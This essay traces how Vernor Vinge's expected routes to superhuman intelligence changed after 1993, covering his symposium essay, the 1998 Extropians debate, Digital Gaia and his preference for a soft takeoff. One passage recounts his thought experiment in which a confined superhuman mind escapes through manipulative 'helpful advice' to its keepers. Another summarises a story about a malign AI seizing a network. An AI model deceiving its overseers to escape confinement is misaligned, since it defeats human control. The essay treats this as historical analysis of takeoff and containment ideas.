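# How Vernor Vinge's expected routes to superhuman intelligence changed after 1993

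## What Vinge argued in 1993: several routes to superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction that won several Hugo Awards. He popularised the idea of a technological singularity, chiefly through a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993, in which he predicted that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years. He also said a good deal in 1993 about people and networks, although readers often take his prediction as a forecast about one very clever machine. In later talks and essays he gave more weight to enhanced human minds, networks of people and computers, and a world full of small communicating processors. How far this was a change of mind depends on how much of it he had already argued in 1993.

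Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which superhuman intelligence exists and further progress becomes much harder for humans to foresee. He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point where a simple model fails, and did not mean that anything becomes infinite. The most familiar route to superhuman intelligence is stand-alone AI, a machine built as an AI project that is superhumanly intelligent by itself. Another is intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human intellectual ability through tools, interfaces and human-computer teams. In 1993 Vinge also counted computer networks as IA, but he later listed them separately. His later talks also used two terms for the speed of the transition to superhuman intelligence. A hard takeoff happens within hours or days and without obvious warning, while a soft takeoff takes years, so people can respond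 while it happens.

### The symposium essay

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Computer interfaces might become so intimate that one could reasonably call their users superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since a breakthrough is more likely if several fields could produce it than if it depends on one. But having more routes helps only to the extent that they can fail independently, and by Vinge's own account, all but the biological route depend in large part on better computer hardware.

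Vinge also based his date on the hardware trend, extrapolating the "amazingly steady curve" of improvement over the previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Researchers disagreed about how close computers were to matching the human brain. Vinge described a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992. A minority there thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines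 might be short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge considered what would happen if this last group was right. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and nothing would ever "wake up". He thought progress would then end, though people would probably regard the result as a golden age.

Vinge based his account of what would follow the first superhuman intelligence on the work of I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would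 be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge accepted Good's reasoning but did not expect the machine to be docile, arguing that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

He expected the runaway to be fast, in effect a hard takeoff, though he did not use that term. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests changes in the world itself. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running the same experiments at much higher speed would differ from us as much as we differ from animals. He wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and cited a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours.

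### Where he had one machine in mind

Much of the essay reads as though stand-alone AI were the only route that mattered, most clearly in its argument about confinement. K. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed that people could confine superhuman devices with physical barriers or rules and use their results safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are shut in your house with a limited data link to your masters outside. They think a million times more slowly than you do, so a year of your thinking takes about half a minute of their time. Within some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

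This prisoner is only what Vinge called weakly superhuman, a mind of human quality running fast. He thought strong superhumanity would differ in kind from a fast human mind, just as he doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. He also thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

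All this concerns a self-contained system that is separate from its makers. It applies poorly to a network that includes its own users, or to a person with a better interface. Vinge's treatment of the sceptics also focuses on separate machines. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines, and Vinge conceded that if they were right there might never be a Singularity. Given his own list of routes, he conceded too much, because an argument that machines cannot think doesn't rule out amplifying human intelligence, where a human still does the thinking.

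Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge looked beyond the single machine. He wrote that if networking spread far enough, into "ubiquitous embedded systems", it might seem as if all our artefacts had woken at once. This was an early version of the route he later called Digital Gaia, and in 1993 he gave it one sentence. He also imagined strongly superhuman minds communicating at bandwidths far beyond speech, copying and merging pieces of themselves, and growing or shrinking to fit the problem at hand.

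### Intelligence amplification

When people talk of creating superhuman beings, Vinge observed, "they are usually imagining an AI project". He thought networks and interfaces could also lead to superhuman intelligence, though they seem more mundane. Intelligence amplification (IA) was already under way, he argued, mostly without its developers recognising it, because every improvement in people's access to information and to one another is in some sense a gain over natural intelligence. Someone with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

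Vinge thought it very likely that intelligence amplification (IA) was "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. An AI project must first work out what human intelligence consists of and then build all of it into a machine. IA adds to an intelligence that already works, so the hardest development problems have been solved. He cited ideas about the origin and evolution of life as a precedent, though he called it conjectural. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that living things began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which organisms benefit one another, is the great driving force in evolution.

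This argument is about starting points, and gives no reason to expect that additions to a human mind will keep improving it until the combination is superhuman. The human's own speed and memory stay the same, and may at some stage hold the rest back. The example of the PhD at the workstation doesn't settle this, because full marks may only show that the test was too easy. Vinge expected AI research and research on networks and interfaces to help each other, and he wanted people to see the latter as equally profound and potentially as wild. He was not asking anyone to neglect AI or fund it less.

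He then listed seven projects for ordinary computer science departments. One was to build displays and controls that let people use their intuition to guide hill-climbing (searching for the best solution by repeated small improvements) and other work usually left to machines. Another was to have artists work more closely with graphics programs. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, hoping this would do for IA what admitting computers had done for AI. Organisers did later hold such contests. He also asked for interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a computer, and noted that strong commercial interest was already driving that work.

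Vinge also saw decision support systems and groupware as ways to amplify human intelligence. He thought decision support systems, programs that advise managers and other users, were too much like oracles, and he wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user. With groupware, software for teams on a local network, he proposed treating the team as a "combination organism" that would be more effective than its members. It would need something like its own rules of order, so that the group could stay focused and use each member's expertise without the member's ego getting in the way. He limited this proposal to working teams because in a political meeting the software would simply enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

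The last item on the list was the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. Vinge thought it was progressing faster than anything else on the list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He believed that the computer systems of the day would break down under their own complexity if administrators couldn't get help from what he called the USENET "group mind". Group minds became the subject of a talk he gave nearly twenty years later. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed text of the essay, kept the remark about the Internet's speed but dropped the prediction that it might get there first. Vinge also cut many other asides from that version, including Bear's story and USENET, so the omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

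Vinge also considered direct connections between nerves and machines. He started from artificial limbs, for which engineers could already make devices that carry signals from nerve to silicon. He thought links into the brain were feasible at low data rates, because people learn flexibly and the electrodes might not need to reach exactly the right neurons. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick their words from menus. The optic nerve might carry about 1 megabit per second, ten thousand times as much, but surgeons would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a channel of that size to the ones the brain already has would be harder still. Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain was forming, and so proposed experiments on animal embryos, though he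 expected no success in the early years.

### Whether amplification is safer

Vinge had hoped that this survey would turn up "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", but he concluded that it had not. He claimed only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

One reason came from an informal reviewer of the essay, who pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". The other was that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them see competition as deadly, so a creature designed from scratch might turn out more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Taken at face value, this favours stand-alone AI. Vinge did not find the network route reassuring either, since some people would see it as a nightmare for an Internet to wake up along with all of humanity.

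*The Singularity Warfare* (2025), which misdates the essay to 1983, presents IA as the alternative Vinge proposed to reduce the risk of a bad outcome. Vinge had initially hoped IA would be safer, but he reported that this hope had failed. He still preferred IA as an ideal. When he asked what people would want if they could tailor the Singularity to their wishes, his answer began with humans becoming their own successors.

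### Before 1993

Vinge had been interested in IA for thirty years by then. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalled writing "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school, and choosing IA instead of AI as its subject. *Analog* published the story in March 1966. Its hero is a chimpanzee whose brain scientists have joined to a powerful computer. Because nobody cut a temporary connection, he has also absorbed the entire files of the United States government, and he escapes. The general who recaptures him wants to stop the research before anyone tries it on a human. "Who are you going to give godhood to first," he asks the scientist in charge, and warns that one unstable choice could mean the death or domestication of the human race. But when he learns that the Soviets have wired up a dog and that one of their leaders intends to be next, he decides that his own side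 must enhance a human first.

The worry about an elite was therefore in print 27 years before the reviewer raised it, as was the arms race. Fisher and Severini (2025) claim in *Making AI Inevitable* that the appeal to competitive advantage was new to Vinge's argument in 1993. It may have been new to his essays, but he had already used it in his fiction, where amplification was the technology that nobody could give up without falling behind. His fiction also featured AI. In the novella "True Names" (1981), as Salon (1999) summarised it, people working under online identities fight a malign artificial intelligence for control of a worldwide network.

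In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry opens with the prediction that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own", and it doesn't specify whether these would be machines or amplified humans. Fisher and Severini quote Vinge as writing that the means "cannot yet be predicted" and were "not important".

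The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, nonetheless describes the prediction as one of superintelligent AI, produced by an AI that improves its own design. This reads Good's machine into a column in which Vinge had declined to choose a route. But a 2001 interview with Vinge, which the dictionary also quotes, gives the reading some support. Vinge recalled that the idea came to him on a panel in 1982. He had reasoned that the future would become unknowable once a human-equivalent intelligence arrived, because "the creative impetus would not be from us". His description sounds more like a machine than like a person with better tools.

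### What would count as a shift

Vinge had already considered AI, amplified people and networks by 1993, and he had come to IA first. If he changed his mind later, the change must be in how he weighed these routes and why he preferred one to another. One clear candidate is the weight he gave embedded processors, which got a single sentence in 1993, but by 1998 distributed systems were at the top of his list. Another is his reason for favoring IA. In 1993 he recommended it because it looked easier, but by 2005 he was arguing that it would make the transition slower, which he had not suggested in 1993.

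## 1995 to 1998: distributed systems move to the top of his list

In June 1995 *Wired* published "Singular Visionary", a short interview in which Vinge described the Singularity purely in terms of machines. He told Kelly that if people make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small step to machines smarter than any human, and the human era ends there. He did not mention networks, interfaces or biology, the other routes in his 1993 essay. A few lines in an interview are weak evidence of how he weighed the routes, but they affected how others read him. When critics debated his ideas three years later, the physicist Michael Nielsen opened his comment with this passage, and the economist Robin Hanson took from it the claim that things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point.

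Kelly also asked Vinge how far he would like to travel in time. Vinge chose fifty years because the Singularity would come within that time if he was right, so he would know the answer either way. His choice therefore doesn't show that he had pushed back the range of 2005 to 2030 that he gave in 1993. A year later he was writing of thirty years again.

He was less sure what would become of a person who took part. He said he dreamed of being much smarter and living forever, but that a mind of human capacity lacks the depth to fill even 10,000 years, so anyone who lived that long would have to keep growing. He compared the self to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which colours a bathtub and faintly tints a swimming pool but disappears in the Atlantic. A person grown a million or a billion times larger would resemble the original about as much as an adult resembles a zygote.

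### A world of shifting selves

Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, applied the same worry to a whole world of connected machines. He wrote the essay for the British national science fiction convention, whose theme was evolution. He thought many people fear superhuman intelligence because they remember how humans have treated animals and because they see evolution as one creature succeeding at another's expense. He offered two other models of competition.

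One was bacteria, which pass genetic material directly to one another, across a very wide range of types. They compete and eat each other, but both winners and losers contribute genes to later solutions. Vinge described the whole bacterial kingdom as a library holding some 4 billion years of solutions, many of them out of use. For example, oxygen drove the strictly anaerobic bacteria from the open surface almost 2 billion years ago, but they survive in niches. Bacteria draw on this library when they become resistant to an antibiotic.

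The other model was the business corporation. Corporations also compete mainly through knowledge, and what the losers know can outlast them. Unlike bacteria, corporations come in every size and can have layers of organisation. They can grow by merging and shrink by splitting.

Vinge then imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. A node would have a recognisable identity only while a slow link separated it from the rest, and those separations would keep changing. Large minds could form to work on a very hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, for tasks that needed mobility or allowed little communication. In 1993 he had sketched minds that merge and change size, but here they were the norm in a networked world. He admitted that this world would still be frightening because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but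 he thought it need not be cruel.

This is less reassuring than Vinge suggests. Genes survive in the bacterial library while the bacteria that carried them die in enormous numbers, and people survive the failure of a company because they have lives outside it. A mind that existed only inside the system would have no such protection. The essay is also about what the world might be like after the Singularity, and Vinge did not say in it how likely this kind of system was to get there first, though he did so two years later.

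### The bet of September 1998

The occasion was a debate that Hanson organised. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied in writing. The discussion continued for two weeks from 6 September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, where transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to go beyond human biological limits) debated the future.

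On 12 September a list member raised the question of routes to superhuman intelligence. Finney (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, pointed out that advanced AI does not seem to cause the Singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. In the novel, technology gives people something like telepathy and joins them in a group mind. Finney did not know whether Vinge took this idea seriously outside his fiction.

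Vinge wrote his own account of the routes on 15 September, and Hanson forwarded it to the list the next day. Vinge began by claiming only that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand than past progress. For planning, he distinguished three outcomes (no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff) and thought each could come about in many ways.

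He then reviewed the routes from his 1993 essay and commented on their speed. He thought AI had a high possibility of a hard takeoff. Intelligence amplification (IA) might develop slowly and then become explosive, and it could also "sneak up on us" from research the public would not think relevant.

Two further ideas had impressed him since 1993. One was the evolution of fine-grained distributed systems, in which very many small processors communicate with no central machine. The other was Metaman, the network route, in which humanity and its computers, networks and databases act as one superhuman intelligence. He credited "Greg Stockman", evidently meaning Gregory Stock, whose book gave the route its name. He also recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference thought this version had already happened centuries earlier.

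Finally he ranked the outcomes from most to least probable, as if he were betting:

| Place | Outcome | Speed, according to Vinge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fine-grained distributed system | Very hard takeoff |
| 2 | No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity | None |
| 3 and 4, tied | IA | Perhaps slow to develop, then perhaps explosive |
| 3 and 4, tied | Metaman | Probably very gentle |
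| 5 | Left blank | |

Vinge filled four places in his ranking and left the fifth blank. Stand-alone AI is not among the four, so the message does not show where he ranked it. He had listed it a few lines earlier, so he had not given up on it. He gave no probabilities, and he may have thought even his favourite had much less than an even chance. He called the exercise "really foolish" and timestamped his ranking to the second.

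Even so, the order shows that Vinge had moved away from the idea of one clever computer, but not towards human-based routes. A fine-grained distributed system is still a machine intelligence, although nobody builds it as a single AI project. He ranked IA and Metaman, the two routes that clearly include humans, below the chance that nothing would happen at all. He also now listed the two separately.

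In 1998 Vinge expected distributed systems to bring a very sudden transition, though in later years he associated them with a soft takeoff. He hoped for a slow transition, which he wrote in his replies to the commentators would be "ever so much safer". The worst case he described was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superhuman intelligence would win for good. As each spied on the other with better and better technology, the race would come down to a few final hours in which both took very big chances. He thought this might be an extinction event.

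### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge had already explained in his reply to Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, why he ranked failure so high. He asked readers to imagine writing an essay in 2050 on why it had been obvious all along that none of the expected events would happen. He thought the most likely barrier was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to the Counterpoint, a software system's maximum effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's speed, bandwidth and memory.

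To illustrate how severe this would be, with numbers that are not Vinge's, suppose that effectiveness equals log₂ of the number of hardware units. A system with 2²⁰ units, about a million, has an effectiveness of 20. A system with 2⁴⁰ units has about a million times as much hardware, but its software is only twice as effective, at 40. Each doubling of the hardware adds one point, so if the hardware doubles every two years, going from 20 to 40 takes forty years and going from 40 to 80 takes eighty.

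Vinge did not claim that the law was true. He called his wording "a bungle" because he had given no hint of how to measure the "effectiveness of a software system", and without a measure nobody can test the law. Its scope is also unclear. As worded, it applies to all software, however people produce it. But Vinge went on to describe a way of escaping it, so he presumably meant software that people design in the conventional way.

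In 1993, Vinge had pictured failure as hardware levelling off. Now he pictured one in which hardware could keep improving and it would make little difference. In his example, set in 2050, every attempt to build a large and complex system "goes down in flames", and historians remember the Y2K problem, the failure of old programs to handle dates after 1999, as the first famous case. The underlying difficulty is coordinating "serious distributed computing".

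Vinge thought the way people made software would be a better sign of where things were going than system failures, some of which he expected even on the way to a Singularity. If people still called it software engineering and still used deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to use non-deterministic, biological methods to get the performance they wanted from very powerful hardware, the Singularity was probably coming. In that case, ten or fifteen years later, people might best describe the most powerful systems as they would describe animals. He called all this more speculative than usual. In his reply to the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, he added other signs, including lasting technological unemployment and leading research groups that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers.

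The first two outcomes on his list therefore depend largely on the same question, whether huge numbers of processors can be coordinated. In the first, a system made of that many processors becomes superhuman, and in the second, engineers fail to coordinate them. If biological methods could manage that complexity, the route he thought most likely would be open, but if they could not, he expected no Singularity, or at least none by that route.

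Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, doubted that evolution would help so much. He wrote that if someone can model a small insect today, having a million times more memory and speed in forty years will give them "a lot of very fast insects" unless design methods also improve. He added that evolving better designs automatically might be too slow for some uses, such as spacecraft control, and too dangerous for others, such as nuclear power plants. Vinge did not address this in his reply to Chislenko, but he discussed safety in his reply to More. He thought biological methods would probably be more reliable than conventional ones for extremely large systems, and said people had trusted their lives to unpredictable animals before, giving Lassie, the heroic dog of film and television, as his example. The example is more a joke than an argument, since people can train and watch a dog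 in ways that may not carry over to a system too complex for them to understand.

### What the critics disputed

*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), a chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader*, later reprinted eight of the thirteen commentaries. Few of the thirteen commentators made the choice of route their main point. They mostly disputed how fast the change would be, whether people could know anything about what came after it, and whether the new minds would dominate. Max More thought that closer integration of humans and machines was the most likely source of superintelligence.

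More saw no reason why human-level AI should lead quickly to something much smarter, because humans already had that level of intelligence and had not yet raised it. He also argued that even a superintelligence that arrived suddenly would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so the world would change more gradually. Vinge answered that most people he met doubted that machines would reach human level at all, and here he brought in Murphy's Counterpoint. On speed, he referred More to his own reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

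On the list, Hanson quoted the part of that reply about speed, which repeated the 1993 essay's argument that machines will run "what if" experiments much faster than people can. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he saw two problems with that idea. Economic growth had risen greatly over the hundred thousand years up to a century ago, although brains ran no faster. In the century since, computers had become vastly faster, but growth had not increased much.

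Finney suggested that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to affect the total. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double every two years. That would be extraordinary growth, but much slower than a transition within hours or days. Hanson's first problem is the weaker of the two, because even if past growth had other causes, future growth could still respond to faster minds.

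Vinge conceded more on unknowability. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all, but that humans can, so they could grasp at least the general nature of a greater mind. Bostrom added that if nothing about the world after the Singularity were predictable, nobody would have any reason to try to bring about a good one. Vinge had no "killer argument" against Hanson and still felt that superhumans would be unknowable, but he said that a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

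Vinge described a creature much like a human but with extraordinarily good intuition. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, while a vast internal society of simpler agents did most of the mental work below it. He took this idea from *Society of Mind*, by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, and acknowledged that some of his points about superhumans relied on analogies with distributed systems. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

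Michael Lorrey, in a message to which den Otter (1998) replied, argued that the Singularity is a horizon that people never reach, because their own minds grow as they approach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see it that way, but he returned to the same analogy of processes forming and dissolving in distributed systems. If some of those processes were at least as powerful as a human mind, he found it hard to describe this as "us" moving along to better things.

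Nielsen questioned whether superhuman machines would take over. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species, depending on the definition, and new minds might settle in a niche that people hardly use. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He added that, unfortunately, second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck where people live.

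In the case of uploading, which means copying a human brain into a computer and running it there, the route itself was in dispute. Hanson had told the list that Vinge explicitly disavowed Bostrom's scenario of nanotechnology and uploads. In his message of 15 September, Vinge said he did not consider himself to have written uploads off. He liked that they avoid most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. But he thought an upload that merely ran faster would be only weakly superhuman and would never grow beyond its original design.

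About half an hour after forwarding that message, Hanson conceded defeat, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had wanted to focus the debate on one specific idea, but concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that superhumans would bring big changes. Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come, but would not elaborate on or defend them.

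Hanson (1998) told the list in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* that Vinge had warned that university work might make his replies slow or brief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist who was far more certain than Vinge that the Singularity was coming, thought Hanson was asking the wrong person. *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Hanson, 1998) quotes an exchange in which Yudkowsky called Vinge's idea correct but too abstract to debate until someone supplied a specific model. In another message, Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, so others could defend it just as well.

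Hanson's complaint is a little harsh about speed in general, since Vinge did have an argument, even if he mostly repeated it. But it is fair about the outcome Vinge had just ranked first. Vinge wrote that fine-grained distributed systems had impressed him "a lot", but he did not explain why an intelligence spread over countless small processors should arrive so suddenly.

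## 1999 to 2008: Digital Gaia, and amplification as a way to slow the transition

By 2005 Vinge could describe in some detail how a world of small communicating processors might come about, though he still said little about how it would become intelligent. He was still calling this route "fine-grained distributed systems", as he had in 1998. *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008) calls it Digital Gaia, meaning a network of embedded microprocessors effective enough to count as a superhuman being.

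### How the physical world might wake up

Since the 1980s, manufacturers have put microcontrollers (tiny computers on a single chip) into goods such as typewriters because software is cheaper than moving parts. In a 2006 talk at the Austin Game Conference, Vinge described what could follow. The chips begin to communicate with one another. They become cheap enough to throw away, so they spread to objects that never had a computer. Engineers add sensors and effectors (parts that move or change something), so the network can act on its surroundings as well as observe them.

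Each processor must also be able to determine its position. Vinge called a device with this ability a localizer, and thought the ability would be much harder to achieve than spreading the chips. A localizer sends a pulse to a neighbour and times the reply. The distance is c(t − r)/2, where c is the speed of light, t is the total time and r is the neighbour's known delay before replying. If the pulse and reply spend 60 nanoseconds in transit, the neighbour is about 9 metres away. Each node exchanges pulses with only a dozen or so others, within 10 to 20 metres, but it also passes on information about its neighbours, so thousands of nodes scattered around a room could compute their relative positions without satellite navigation.

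Vinge (2005) had already proposed that "reality should be its own database" in an April 2005 talk at USENIX, a conference for people who build and run computer systems. Each object would carry its own record of what it is and where it is, so nobody would have to enter the record and keep it up to date, as in a conventional database. The object could send this record to nearby objects, which could relay it anywhere in the world, so you could find a lost wrench by querying it.

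Vinge's fiction shows what people might do with this. Vinge (2005) cited his story "Fast Times at Fairmont High" to illustrate the distributed route. According to MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision*, the novel *Rainbows End* shares the story's setting, San Diego in 2025, where private and shared virtual realities cover everything people see. To keep a virtual wall in place over a real one, a wearable computer needs the wall's exact position and the exact direction its user is looking, which localizers would supply.

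In the 2006 talk Vinge said the real world would have "awakened" by this stage only in the sense in which people call phones smart, which does not require the network to be intelligent. He went on to imagine a superhuman entity arising from large numbers of creative people working together over the network, which is closer to the network route than to Digital Gaia. Near Future Laboratory's *Vernor Vinge Notes* (2006) agreed that such groups mattered and described photo sharing and blogging as stronger signs of them than Vinge had suggested, but called "superhuman" an "awful choice of language".

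At USENIX, Vinge suggested that writing software for very large systems whose purpose nobody can fully specify would become more like evolution, embryology, teaching or sociology. This developed his 1998 remark about biological methods. It bears on whether anyone could manage the complexity, but doesn't show that the result would be superhuman. Treder (2008) made a similar point about nanotechnology in *Vinge's Singularity*. Engineers who could fit a supercomputer into a grain of sand and network millions of the grains would easily have enough hardware, but would still lack the software and an understanding of how intelligence arises in the human body.

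### Dependence on the chips

Vinge also used the USENIX talk to warn about embedded processors. He presented four scenarios, and in the first, "The Machines Stop", exponential growth in computing ends in sudden collapse. He doubted that software would cause a complete failure as long as people used many different programs. Semiconductors worried him more because they are everywhere, and certain parts are so uniform that one threat could disable them all. An electromagnetic pulse was the obvious example, but he thought the danger was general.

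Vinge blamed a psychological blind spot that lets people happily ignore a catastrophic risk when nobody can quantify it and the rewards of the risky behaviour keep growing. He wanted much more discussion of the known threats and wanted society to encourage hobbyists who work without semiconductors. He thought these hobbyists would not save many lives in a collapse, but "might save civilization". Digital Gaia would make the problem worse, because more of the physical world would stop working if chips failed.

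Another of the four scenarios, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", also assumed better hardware, along with "spectacular (and malignant)" improvements in software. Vinge listed it as an alternative to the Singularity, but a world in which every object reports its position would suit a police state. In 2006 he said the surveillance he was describing would make the US government's idea of total information awareness look trivial.

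### From a very hard takeoff to a soft one

In 1998 Vinge had expected fine-grained distributed systems to bring a very hard takeoff, but at USENIX he used them to picture a soft one. He asked the audience to imagine the distributed scenario unfolding over years, with time to plan and "time to create good feeling with the new entities". He did not explain the change. The slide describing this scenario comes from a part of the talk that he labelled as speculation bordering on fantasy, so the scenario may have been only an example.

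Either speed is plausible. Putting processors into billions of objects takes years, and people would notice. But the hardware might do nothing remarkable for a long time until someone found a way to coordinate it, and new software can spread through an existing network very quickly. A slow installation followed by a sudden awakening would fit both of Vinge's descriptions.

### The case for amplification in September 2005

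Five months later Vinge gave the opening talk at a conference at Stanford University. Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) announced the theme as "Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Amplification" and advertised 350 attendees. *Accelerating Change* (2005), an attendee's notes, gives the title of Vinge's talk as a question about whether we can avoid a hard takeoff. The organisers had scheduled AI for Saturday and intelligence amplification (IA) for Sunday, so they were probably responsible for some of the talk's emphasis on IA.

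Vinge thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but that it could itself be catastrophic. He saw many reasons for hope if it came as a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff, which he now thought might take less than 100 hours, would be more like an earthquake or an avalanche. It might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup, or at the climax of an arms race, and he found it very hard to be optimistic about any of these. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, a reference page on a forum much used by AI safety researchers, still describes him as preferring a soft takeoff. However, the page defines the term only for AI, while Vinge applied it to every route to superhuman intelligence.

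Vinge did not consider stopping the research a serious option. He wrote that there were very good arguments that bans were "an exercise in futility". His notes don't give them, but one follows from his older point about competition, since a country that gives up a powerful technology leaves it to its rivals. If nobody can stop the research, people can still try to influence which kinds go faster.

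Vinge favoured intelligence amplification (IA) as a way to slow the transition, both by itself and combined with other routes. Thousands of researchers were already working on IA, many of them without thinking about the Singularity. He thought it might also help researchers keep up as events moved towards a runaway. Together with the Internet, it could let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow what was happening and offer "safe counsel".

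Vinge put these points under the heading "Trying for a soft takeoff", but he admitted that IA "might not slow the transition". He claimed that people might be able to think about events and keep some control over them, which is weaker and easier to defend than the claim that IA would give people more time.

Tools that help people monitor AI research also help people do it, so a better-equipped laboratory may reach the runaway sooner. Intelligence amplification makes the transition safer only if it improves oversight more than it speeds up development, and Vinge gave no reason to expect that. It also would not help much with the innocent experiment, because nobody would know to watch it.

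The audience seems to have accepted Vinge's aim. Udell (2005) reported in *Accelerating Change 2005* that everyone wanted a soft takeoff and probably did not want a hard one, "not that we'll have a choice".

Amplification was less popular with some attendees. Udell described vocal attendees who were unhappy when the entrepreneur Scott Rafer said that strong AI, meaning true machine intelligence, might not arrive in their lifetimes, but that collaborative tagging and filtering would bring many of its benefits anyway. They also disliked hearing Peter Norvig, Google's director of search quality, describe Google's "AI in the middle" as a clever mediator between intelligent writers and intelligent readers. Because these complaints were about Rafer and Norvig, they are weak evidence of how people took Vinge's talk. Udell preferred to work with "ordinary human intelligence, social systems, and networks"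 in the meantime.

### Gannis's objection

Vinge included an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, based on the same worry about evolved instincts that had made Vinge doubt IA's safety in 1993. Gannis argued that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and that machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. If humans were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge agreed with all but the last point, and now offered two ways to reduce the danger.

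One was to encourage public research, since nobody could ban secret military work on IA. The other was to let as many people as possible benefit. He said this was "not simply a matter of democracy and freedom", because humanity as a whole was already a source of greater-than-human wisdom that technology could draw on step by step.

These remedies address the danger of a small elite better than the danger Gannis described. If many people have similar powers, they can restrain one who turns violent, and open research makes it harder for a secret programme to get far ahead. But the remedies don't remove anyone's violent instincts. Wide access also gives the same powers to more people, which does more harm than good if attacking is easier than defending. Vinge raised this problem himself in a 2007 talk, when he asked how close technology was to "giving irritable individuals the power to kill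 us all".

Access also has to spread before any one group gains a decisive lead, and in 1998 Vinge had thought IA might become explosive after a slow start. On the other hand, Gannis's comparison is too favourable to the machines. He said only that they *could* be less destructive, and Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would favour machines without safe restraints. A designer may leave out the violent tendencies humans inherited from evolution and still put in something just as dangerous.

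### AI in the 2007 talk

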